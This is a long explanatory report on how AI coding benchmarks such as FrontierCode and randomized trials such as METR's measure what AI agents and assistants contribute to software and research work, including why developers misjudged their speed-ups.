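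METR and OpenAI measured different things, which helps explain the contrast. OpenAI examined the problems where bad tests were most likely to occur. A flawed test may also reject some correct solutions but accept the one an agent happens to write. METR counted a test's rejection of a patch as a mistake only if the maintainers would have accepted the patch, so rejecting code that worked but was badly written did not count as a mistake.

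The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. SWE-bench Verified therefore has some errors that raise scores and others that lower them, and they do not reliably cancel out.

SWE-bench Pro gives agents more information so that they are less likely to fail because of a detail they couldn't have known. Human experts rewrite each problem and add a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names and formats that the new code must use. Lu and colleagues object that such prompts give agents far more guidance than a human contributor would get. A short, realistic request leaves room for many correct solutions, and fixed tests cannot anticipate all of them.

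### FrontierCode: a maintainer's standards in a rubric

FrontierCode tries to keep requests short while judging whether a maintainer would merge the result. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, owns the benchmark. For the first version, published in June 2026, more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The agent receives a brief description and the project's general rules for tests and style.

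Maintainers do not review each patch that an agent writes. Instead, they write a rubric for each task in advance, and programs and an AI model apply it:

- Ordinary tests check whether the patch works and whether it breaks anything.
- The project's own commands check that the code builds and follows its formatting rules.
- The agent's own tests run on the old code, where they must fail. A test that passes on the unfixed code has not detected the problem.
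- Limits on the number of files and lines catch patches that change more than they need to.
- An AI model judges readability and fit with the rest of the code against the maintainer's written criteria.

Another AI model can adapt the tests to an agent's choice of function names or error messages, so that correct code isn't rejected. Task authors also check their own rubrics by trying to write a bad patch that passes and a good but unusual one that fails.

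Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails them. One task asks the agent to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass. But if a developer later changed where the function sends its warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch failed.

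A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch receives the weighted share of rubric points that it earned, and the model's score is the average over all its attempts:

score = share of patches with no blocker × average rubric score of those patches

The percentage of patches that a maintainer would merge can therefore be higher than the score, but not lower. For example, if a model scores 49% and its acceptable patches earn 80% of the rubric points on average, about 61% of its patches have cleared every blocker.

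Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, builds on this method with tasks from more projects and of more kinds, including security fixes and improvements to speed. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the criteria are stricter. All six models in Cognition's comparison did worse on the new version:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
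|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from under eight points on version 1.1 to almost 22 on version 2.0, because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost about 10 points each and the others lost between 19 and 26. Claude Fable 5.2's reported score in November 2026 was 49.1%, slightly above the best result in October's table.

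These scores are lower than those on older coding benchmarks partly because the judgement is stricter and partly because the tasks are harder. Cognition hasn't published an experiment that separates the two effects, or a score for human developers. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, so a skilled developer working only from FrontierCode's short descriptions would probably not score 100% either.

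An AI judge can also be too generous to newer models, as the Center for AI Safety's judge was when grading freelance work. FrontierCode's judge has less room for error because maintainers wrote the criteria in detail and ordinary programs do much of the checking. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode misclassifies patches 81% less often than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in the same post they give the 81% figure only for bad patches that pass, compared with SWE-bench Pro alone. The most direct check would be to show maintainers a sample of patches from current models and compare their decisions with the benchmark's, as METR did for SWE-bench Verified. Cognition hasn't reported such a comparison.

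Cognition also has a commercial interest in the ranking, because it trains its own coding models. SWE-2 appears to be the latest of them, since an earlier one was SWE-1.6. If so, Cognition published a result in which its own model came last of the six and lost the most points. Outsiders still can't check the scores, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists results for the earlier version of the benchmark, but Epoch AI took them from Cognition's leaderboard, not from its own runs.

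## METR's 2025 randomized trial with open-source developers

METR's estimates of how long its staff would need to fix an agent's patches left out the time spent instructing the agent, but the trial that supplied the issues measured the whole process. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to complete issues in their own projects when they could use AI tools. The developers believed the tools had saved them 20% of their time.

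The trial measures how much AI helps an expert who stays in charge of the work. The developers could ignore the AI, correct it or start again without it. An agent may save an expert time by finding the right file, even if it finishes almost nothing alone. It may also slow an expert down despite finishing many test tasks. The 19% slowdown therefore can't be compared directly with the success rates of agents working alone.

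### Sixteen developers and 246 issues

The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and made about 1,500 changes each. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. They included scikit-learn and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, as well as stdlib-js, the JavaScript library from METR's study of agents' patches. METR found the developers through professional contacts, online forums and messages to active contributors, and paid them $150 an hour.

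Each developer listed real bugs, features and other improvements they wanted to work on, and tried to split anything large into pieces of two hours or less. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each issue to decide whether the developer could use AI.

On AI issues, developers could use any AI tool or none. On no-AI issues, they could use a search engine but no generative AI. For most AI issues they used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. The model was usually Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR taught each developer the basics of Cursor in a 30-minute call.

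One issue came from stdlib-js, where a function that splits text into sentences treated the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The issue was assigned to the no-AI group, and the fix took 24 minutes.

Developers recorded their screens, submitted their code for the project's usual review, and reported how long they worked before and after the review. The completion time is the sum of the two, so it includes the work needed to satisfy the project's reviewers. The developers completed 136 AI issues and 110 no-AI issues, averaging two hours each.

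### Why METR randomized issues instead of people

METR randomized issues rather than developers, so every developer worked both with and without AI. A slow developer therefore raised the times in both conditions, and the comparison had 246 issues instead of 16 developers. If METR had given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, chance differences between people could easily have hidden or imitated an effect of AI. For example, if two of the eight developers in one group always took twice as long as everyone else, that group's average time would be 25% higher even if AI made no difference.

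The developers also defined each issue before they knew whether they could use AI for it. Some earlier studies measured output in lines of code or pull requests. AI can increase both without anyone getting more done, because its code may be longer than necessary and developers may split the same work into more pull requests.

Issues differ a great deal in length, so Becker and colleagues used each developer's forecast as a measure of difficulty:

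log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 for issues where AI was allowed and 0 for the others. δ describes how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and β is the effect of AI. The model uses logarithms because AI is likely to change times by a percentage rather than a fixed number of minutes. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1.

Suppose a developer forecasts that, without AI, a bug fix will take one hour and a new feature two. She fixes the bug without AI in 50 minutes and builds the feature with AI in 119 minutes. The feature took 138% longer than the bug fix, but she had expected it to take twice as long even without AI. If actual times rise in proportion to forecasts (δ = 1), we can compare each task's time as a share of its forecast, which is 83% for the bug fix and 99% for the feature. Dividing 99 by 83 gives 1.19, so the estimated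 effect of AI is 19% more time (β ≈ 0.17).

Before adjustment, the AI issues took 34% longer on average than the no-AI issues. The AI issues were also slightly harder, as developers forecast that they would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A regression that adjusts for this difference estimates that issues took 19% longer with AI. The adjustment does not favour either side, because developers made their forecasts before the issues were randomly assigned.

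A single pair of issues can't show the effect of AI, because the developer may have misjudged how long one of them would take. The uncertainty of the trial's estimate implies that actual times typically differed from the regression's predictions by a factor of almost two. With that much variation, a 19% effect is undetectable in a few issues but can be detected in 246.

### What people expected and what happened

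Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate answers. The experts knew how the trial worked, which projects took part and how much experience the developers had with AI tools. The last column shows what each figure would mean for an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on time | Time with AI |
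|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the work | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

With AI, the developers took about one and a half times as long as they thought they had. The trial hardly changed their estimate of the time AI saved them, which was 24% beforehand and 20% afterward.

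METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for the measured effect as 2% to 39% more time. The slowdown could therefore have been negligible, but even the lowest value is far from the 20% saving that developers reported. METR (2025) said that the evidence was stronger for this gap between reported and measured effects than for the slowdown, and that the gap was more likely to appear in other settings. It considered making the gap the headline of its main chart, but kept the slowdown because it trusted the measurement and did not want to play down a result that conflicted with its own research on time horizons.

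The developers had a reasonable idea of which issues would take longer. Their forecast times correlated with actual times at 0.64 for issues where AI was allowed and 0.59 for the others. They also had some idea of where AI would be useful, but they overestimated how much it would help overall. AI did not slow them down on issues where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and it slowed them down most where they expected the least help. They would probably have lost less time if they had used AI only where they expected it to help most, but they would not have saved any on average.

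The developers' two estimates measure slightly different things. The forecast combines separate predictions for every issue. For the later estimate, each developer gave a single number in an exit survey for how much faster or slower AI had made them. None of them had seen the same issue done both with and without AI, so they had little to check their impression against.

### Where the time went

To see how developers worked, METR's team labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. They then removed broken recordings, cases of cheating, and issues where the recording and the reported time differed by more than 20%, which left 84 hours from 74 issues.

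With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They also had somewhat more idle time. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of the time on AI issues, and waiting took about 4%. On an issue that takes 119 minutes with AI and 100 without, these two activities take roughly 15 minutes, less than the 19 minutes that AI added. Prompting, idle time and other work must account for the rest and offset any time the AI saved on coding.

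These shares are approximate because the labelled recordings overrepresent short issues and first drafts. The team labelled short recordings first to get through as many as possible, and many developers didn't record small changes after a review.

### The explanations that Becker and colleagues kept

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations separately, so the results suggest causes but don't prove them.

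They kept five explanations:

1. **Too much faith in AI.** Developers could have avoided any slowdown by leaving the AI off. They probably used it even where it cost them time because they thought it was helping.
2. **Familiarity with the work.** The slowdown was larger on issues where developers called themselves experienced and on those that required little documentation. One developer thought that AI had saved three hours on an unfamiliar feature of the version-control program Git. Another, the maintainer of a specialized part of a project, wrote that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."
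3. **Large, complex projects.** Developers reported that the AI changed unrelated parts of the code, especially when it had to edit a very large file.
4. **Unreliable output.** Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters of them read every line of the AI code they used, and 56% often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour on an issue with AI, then threw everything away and solved it alone.
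5. **Unwritten knowledge.** One developer knew that a particular line had to stay because older data depended on it. The model had no way to know this, and the developer found such details hard to explain in a prompt.

Several of these factors probably worked together. A developer who already knows the solution gains little from a correct suggestion but loses time on a wrong one.

Becker and colleagues rejected six explanations:

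| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Developers who used similar editors for both groups of issues still took 24% longer with AI |
| Developers ignored the rules or rarely used AI | They used AI in about 84% of the recorded AI issues, and in 3 of 54 recorded no-AI issues |
| Developers left some issues unfinished | Those who finished everything still took 21% longer |
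| The measure of time was unreliable | Other ways to measure it also showed a slowdown |
| The regression produced the result | Four other methods of calculation also showed a slowdown |
| Developers used weak models | Most used leading models of the time |

The evidence is mixed on some of the ten explanations whose role in the slowdown is unclear. Developers who said they had experimented with AI, or had used it as much as possible, slowed down more than those who used it as usual. This would fit the idea that the trial itself encouraged overuse, but Becker and colleagues did not consider the difference clear. Changes after review took 15 minutes on issues where AI was allowed and 9 minutes on the others, which could be due to weaker first versions or chance.

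The trial may also not have drawn out the model's full ability. Developers who use Cursor in the normal way get at most a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) from the model at a time. A more expensive set-up could have the model make many attempts and pass on only the best one. The trial has no data on whether this would have helped, but Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies that found a speed-up also used few tokens.

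### Why slower work can feel faster

After the trial, 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor, possibly because they valued ease more than speed. Some reported that AI made the work less tiring, while others noticed no difference.

The software engineer Goedecke argued in *METR's AI productivity study is really good* that developers may also have misjudged their time because working with AI is easier. Someone who can relax or do a small chore while the AI works may feel that time passes more quickly. He considers the reduced effort a real benefit, because a tired programmer who couldn't fix a bug alone may still be able to supervise an AI. The extra idle time in the recordings fits his explanation, but the trial did not test it.

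One participant's account shows how this can happen. The developer is the only active maintainer of a project that recreates much of a web browser in JavaScript, and one of the AI issues was to write many similar tests. The agent ignored conventions visible in neighbouring files, so the developer kept correcting the prompt. Eventually the agent would write three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong again, and the developer had to restart it with the same prompt. The work took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of the forecast hour. Getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, which the developer found more fun than writing repetitive tests by hand but did not think was faster.

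That account illustrates how someone can enjoy a tool, get several good results in a row and overlook the time spent in between. It can't show how long the tests would have taken without AI, and the developer also badly misjudged the time needed for some issues done without AI.

### Little practice with Cursor

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, suggested that this was the main cause of the slowdown. In his view, AI tools take longer to learn than most people expect, so the trial mostly measured developers who were still learning. He pointed out that one of the developers who gained most from AI was also among the most experienced with Cursor.

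Nate Rush, one of the paper's authors, replied that developers in some earlier studies had no more experience with their tools than those in the trial and still became faster. More than 90% of the trial's developers had already used language models, and Cursor is almost identical to VS Code, an editor most of them knew. He also noted that the outside experts knew about the developers' experience and still expected a large speed-up.

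The trial's data give some support to his reply. Developers with and without earlier Cursor experience slowed down by similar amounts. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI issues also made little difference to the slowdown. If developers had faced a steep learning curve, their later issues should have gone faster.

The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared, another developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. That developer was slower with AI, and with both in the group, the estimated effect is close to zero. The trial gives almost no information about highly experienced users. Rush agreed that some skills might take hundreds of hours to develop.

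Rush also raised the possibility that developers who have relied on AI for a long time become worse at working without it. A trial would then find a larger speed-up for them, partly because they had become slower without AI. An employer deciding whether to take the tool away may not care about the reason, but it matters for measuring how good the tool is.

### Experts in large, familiar projects

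Goedecke found familiarity the paper's most convincing explanation. He uses AI mostly for work slightly outside his expertise, and fixes bugs in code he knows well much faster than Claude does. He also observed that almost all the named projects are libraries or compilers. Many other programs depend on such software, so its maintainers are stricter than, say, a start-up that needs a prototype dashboard.

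This limits how widely the result applies but does not make the measurement wrong. Becker and colleagues accept the limit and think AI could help substantially with small new projects or unfamiliar code. In an earlier experiment they cite, developers with AI wrote a basic web server from scratch 56% faster than those without it. Language models' training data probably includes many such servers. Earlier studies of several kinds of work have also tended to find that AI helps less experienced workers more, and METR's trial included no novices.

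The choice of issues also limits how far the result generalizes. Several developers said the issues were normal work but smaller than usual, because METR had asked them to split large ones. The trial left out code review and design discussions. Short, clear issues might favour the AI, but an expert can also finish them quickly without it, so the direction of any bias is uncertain.

The developers' familiarity with their projects also helps to reconcile the trial with METR's time horizons. In early 2025, METR found that AI could complete some software tasks that took people one to two hours, about as long as the issues in the trial. But those times are for people new to a project, who can need many times as long as a maintainer. An agent that does such a task may save a maintainer only a few minutes, and reading its code could take that long.

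### Only sixteen people

The number of issues makes the estimate more precise, but they came from only 16 developers. Becker and colleagues recalculated the confidence interval in several ways that allow for similarities between issues by the same developer. Most gave similar results, but one method, which repeatedly drew random samples of developers and then of their issues, gave a somewhat wider interval. The original interval starts at 2%, so a small amount of widening could make it include zero.

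In a rough check by individual developer, 12 of the 16 were slower with AI. If AI made no difference and each developer was equally likely to be faster or slower, 12 or more would be slower only about 4% of the time.

METR published its data and code, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions a statistical replication by an economist. Reanalyzing the data can find errors in the calculation, but cannot show whether 16 other developers would have had the same result. The participants weren't a random sample of open-source developers, and people who depended heavily on AI may have stayed away because they would have lost it for half their work. No developer gave this reason during recruitment, but one said afterwards that they would be unlikely to take part again because they had to work without AI on half their tasks.

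### Times that developers reported themselves

The developers knew when they were using AI and reported their own working times, so their opinions could have influenced the results. But they thought AI made them faster, so such a bias would probably have led them to report too little time on issues where they could use AI, which would have understated the slowdown.

Becker and colleagues compared the developers' reported times with the length of their screen recordings. On the issues that had both, AI added 25% to the recorded time and 24% to the reported time.

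Reviewers had not finished with 27 issues when the trial ended, so Becker and colleagues filled in the average time developers spent on changes after a review. To test how much this affected the result, they also assumed an hour of changes for these issues in one group and none in the other. The estimated slowdown was 14% when the assumption favoured AI and 23% when it favoured working without it.

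METR paid developers by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by working quickly. This would distort the result only if it affected the two groups differently. Becker and colleagues decided against a bonus for each completed issue because it could have led developers to split up their work or lower their standards.

### Freedom to choose the order and the scope

Developers could work on their issues in any order after the coin flips. If they did the no-AI issues when fresh and left the AI issues for when they were tired, AI would look worse than it was. No developer reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues could not rule it out.

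Developers could also do more work on an issue than they had planned. One said that AI made some tedious extra changes worth doing. Developers produced 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on issues where they could use AI, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). If some of the extra code was useful, the 19% of extra time was not entirely lost. However, the number of lines is a poor measure of useful work when AI code tends to be long. Developers who said that AI had expanded their issues also slowed down less than the others, whereas they would be expected to slow down more if the extra work explained the slowdown.

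Three developers failed to complete a total of seven no-AI issues, and four failed to complete a total of six AI issues. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 issues, most often because the work was harder than expected. Becker and colleagues reviewed the dropped issues and found no sign that AI availability affected the decision. Dropping hard issues only when AI was unavailable would have seriously biased the comparison, because the remaining no-AI issues would have been too easy. The small numbers and the 21% slowdown among developers who finished everything suggest that selective dropping had little effect.

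### The tools of early 2025

Developers finished most of the issues in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4. They worked with one AI assistant at a time. Later tools made it easier to give several agents separate tasks and review the results. Becker and colleagues did not claim that future models would also slow developers down, and METR described the finding as a snapshot.

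Another participant, who works on the code of the forum LessWrong, was struck by how much the models had improved since February and how much less guidance the newer ones needed, according to *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The developer could believe that AI had slowed them down at the time, but found it much harder to believe a few months later.

The impression that AI has become more helpful to developers is plausible because the models have improved, but the trial showed that such impressions are unreliable. In February 2026, METR also thought it likely that AI helped developers more than a year earlier. It based this judgment partly on conversations with participants, because its repeat of the trial had not produced a reliable estimate.

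## METR's repeat of the trial and why it gave no reliable estimate

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to measure how much newer AI tools helped developers. Developers again listed issues from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* but considered them unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI.

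### More developers, newer tools and lower pay

The second trial had 57 developers instead of 16. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The group had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. By then, many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on an issue while the developer does something else. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

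| Group | Developers | Effect of AI on time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so chance could have produced the savings. The returning developers seem to have improved a great deal, but six of the original 16 are missing from their group, and those six may have gained more or less from AI than the others. The small saving among new developers is surprising because METR had expected AI to help more in small, new projects. However, the two intervals overlap too much to show a real difference between the groups.

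### The issues that developers held back

METR found it harder to recruit and keep developers for the second trial than for the first, because more of them refused to work without AI. One returning developer was torn between helping the research and wanting to use AI. The second trial therefore lacked the developers who expected the most from AI.

Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

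Random assignment can't correct for this, because METR could assign only the issues that developers submitted. In the invented example below, six issues each take 100 minutes without AI, and the developer holds back the two that gain most from it:

| Issue | Time with AI | Submitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a subtle bug in familiar code | 115 minutes | Yes |
| Change a default setting | 100 minutes | Yes |
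| Add a small function | 90 minutes | Yes |
| Rewrite a page of documentation | 75 minutes | Yes |
| Convert 40 files to a new format | 30 minutes | No |
| Build a web page that displays test results | 20 minutes | No |

AI cuts the time for all six issues from 600 minutes to 430, a saving of 28%. The four submitted issues take 380 minutes instead of 400, so even a perfect experiment on them would find a saving of only 5%. Recruiting more developers who behaved the same way would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still be near 5% instead of 28%.

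Some developers also submitted issues and then left them unfinished when they could not use AI. One finished none of the issues that had to be done without AI. If developers mostly gave up on the hard issues, this made AI look less useful than it was.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. This assumes that developers can tell which issues gain most from AI. In the first trial they overestimated the benefit, but AI slowed them down most on the issues where they expected the least help. So the issues they held back in the second trial probably gained more than average, though perhaps not as much as they believed.

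The size of the bias is unknown. METR thought selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, but that the missing developers included the most active users of AI. It attributed the problem mainly to rising expectations of AI and partly to the lower pay. Other errors could have made AI look better than it was. For example, some developers said that the quality of their code, or how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. If they did less thorough work with AI, that would explain part of the time saved.

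### Timing work with several agents

Agents also make it harder to say how long an issue took. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The issue took 60 minutes from start to finish but only 20 minutes of her attention. If it would have taken her 50 minutes by hand, AI would appear to have made her 20% slower or saved her 60% of the time, depending on which figure she reports. Developers in the trial told METR that they had trouble reporting their time for this reason.

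### Two misreadings of the results

METR still thinks AI probably helps developers more than it did in early 2025, but describes its trial data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

Some people nevertheless claimed that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, and the blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) corrected this misreading. The figure comes from the ten returning developers, and its interval includes a slowdown of up to 9%. It also refers to a reduction in time per task, which would let someone do about 22% more tasks in the same number of hours.

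Both new estimates suggest a time saving, although neither rules out a slowdown. Some writers said the update had confirmed the 19% slowdown, but that figure came from the first trial, and METR had restated it only for comparison.

### What METR proposed instead

METR suggested six other ways to study the effect of AI on productivity:

- **Shorter, more intensive experiments**, possibly with higher pay, so that more developers accept working without AI.
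- **Fixed tasks**, which METR would choose and participants would complete either with or without AI. Developers could no longer hold back issues, but they would not be doing their own work.
- **Random assignment of developers instead of issues**, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and METR would need more participants to detect the same effect.
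- **Observational data**, from public counts of AI-written code to detailed logs of how people work with agents.
- **Questionnaires** with more careful questions, combined with records of how people spend their time.
- **Tests of agents working alone**, like those behind METR's time horizons.

METR had published an analysis of agent logs a week earlier, and has since published results from a questionnaire and a fixed task.

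### Time savings estimated from agent logs

In February 2026, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code logs that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. GPT-5 read a shortened version of each log and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts of the work without AI. METR estimated the time each person actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message, and it counted each period once even if several agents were running.

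time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time with AI

The seven factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats them as soft upper bounds on the true gain in productivity, partly because people choose to use agents where they expect them to help. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours but gains nothing during four hours of meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall factor of 2.5.

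People also use agents for work that they would otherwise skip. One staff member looked back at eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. Those made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI, so nearly half of the apparent saving came from work that the person would not otherwise have done.

GPT-5's estimates are also rough. METR compared them with only 34 human estimates and found that they were typically within a factor of two to three, but most were too high, which inflates the estimated savings. Epoch AI adapted the method to the code of OpenAI's Codex, using pull requests instead of logs, and likewise warned that the method overestimates the gain in productivity.

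The staff member with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR could not establish that running more agents caused the larger saving. If it did, METR's trials would have understated how much AI could help, because developers in them worked on one issue at a time.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. It asked separately how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The answers can differ widely. For example, a researcher might spend a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, while AI makes no difference to the rest. Her average speed-up would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, but if the website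 contributes little to her research, the value of her work would barely change.

The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For one of these questions, respondents also estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

The survey's estimate for March 2025 covers a month in which METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The estimate may be right, since the survey included different people doing different work, but it is close to what the trial's developers had wrongly believed about their own speed.

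Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew how wrong the trial's developers had been. METR looked more closely at seven respondents who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

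In a role-playing exercise, METR (2026) also had its researchers plan two days of work as if they had much better AI models, with time horizons of about 200 hours. Most thought they would get three to five times as much done as in February 2026, although the organiser warned that optimism might have skewed these guesses.

### Working backwards from the amount of code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a standard economic model to estimate how much more research this represented:

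gain in output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the gain is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The gain is smaller than the increase in code because the model assumes that AI did not help with the rest of the job, such as planning experiments. Kwa found that the result hardly changed when he varied how easily extra code could make up for a lack of other work.

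The result depends much more on what the extra code is worth. Kwa roughly estimated from the first trial's data that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function. If so, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the gain falls to 2.1. Researchers may also write code they barely need, or write more code because they enjoy working with agents. Kwa still considers a gain of about 2.5 reasonable, but others at METR disagree.

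Individual gains also differ from the pace of a whole company, which depends on computing power as well as staff. METR examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold, which METR considered very weak evidence. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

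### One task for everyone

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a small first test of the fixed-task design. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (one that trains an existing AI model further) run faster. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

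This design avoids the main problems of the second trial, since nobody had to give up AI and participants could not choose their own tasks. But there was no group without AI, so METR measured only how much more Fable 5 helped than Opus 4.6, not how much either one helped compared with no AI. The task was also unusually easy to score, because anyone can time a script, while most of a maintainer's issues have no measure that simple.

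## Whole assignments: Epoch's own work, GDPx and Agents' Last Exam

Three evaluations from 2026 gave agents a wider range of assignments than METR's fixed research task and left them more of the preparation. GDPval's prompts are self-contained, but an employee often has to find the right files, learn the house style or choose a method before starting.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. SemiAnalysis built simulated workplaces for its GDPx test, and a group led by the University of California, Berkeley, turned professionals' finished projects into a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. In the first results, the best models met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements, completed 12% of the work in GDPx and earned full marks on 24% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

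### Three tasks from one researcher's job

Epoch AI's test grew out of an attempt by one of its researchers, Anson Ho, to get AI to do his job, which he described in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Ho argued that benchmark designers choose tidy tasks with a clear end because they want tests they can run quickly and automatically. He gave GDPval as an example, because models had matched experts on it while AI's effect on the economy remained small.

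The example only partly supports his argument. Human experts grade GDPval, so automatic scoring can't be the reason its tasks are tidy. Companies also take time to adopt new tools, so AI could have little economic effect for a while even if GDPval measured its abilities correctly.

Ho chose three tasks that Epoch AI's staff had actually done, most of them his own, and favoured work that he expected to be difficult for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on getting agents to do each one, about as much effort as he would make in normal work. A task counted as done if he would use the result. The agents failed all three, and he forecast when they would succeed:

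| Task | What the agent produced | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model | A working page with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about survey results | A readable article with many small errors | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter and a website | The main text in the newsletter, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

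For the article, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the survey questions, the results and earlier articles as examples of style. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the questions and explained the results with unsupported claims. Ho made about 40 comments over two rounds. The model fixed some faults but introduced new ones, and he decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch. The AI gets no such feedback in the Remote Labor Index or GDPval, but in Ho's one example the feedback was not enough.

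The third task is the easiest for a person and takes about two hours of tedious copying. Claude, working through a browser extension, could not select and copy the whole text, so it scrolled through the document and read it one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's browser agent ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. A user who has to watch for such mistakes saves little time.

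Ho finds writing an article easier than building the web page, yet he expected AI to master the writing later. One reason is that improvements in writing are hard to measure, which makes it harder for AI companies to train models to write better. Another is that there is more money in software engineering. The US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000.

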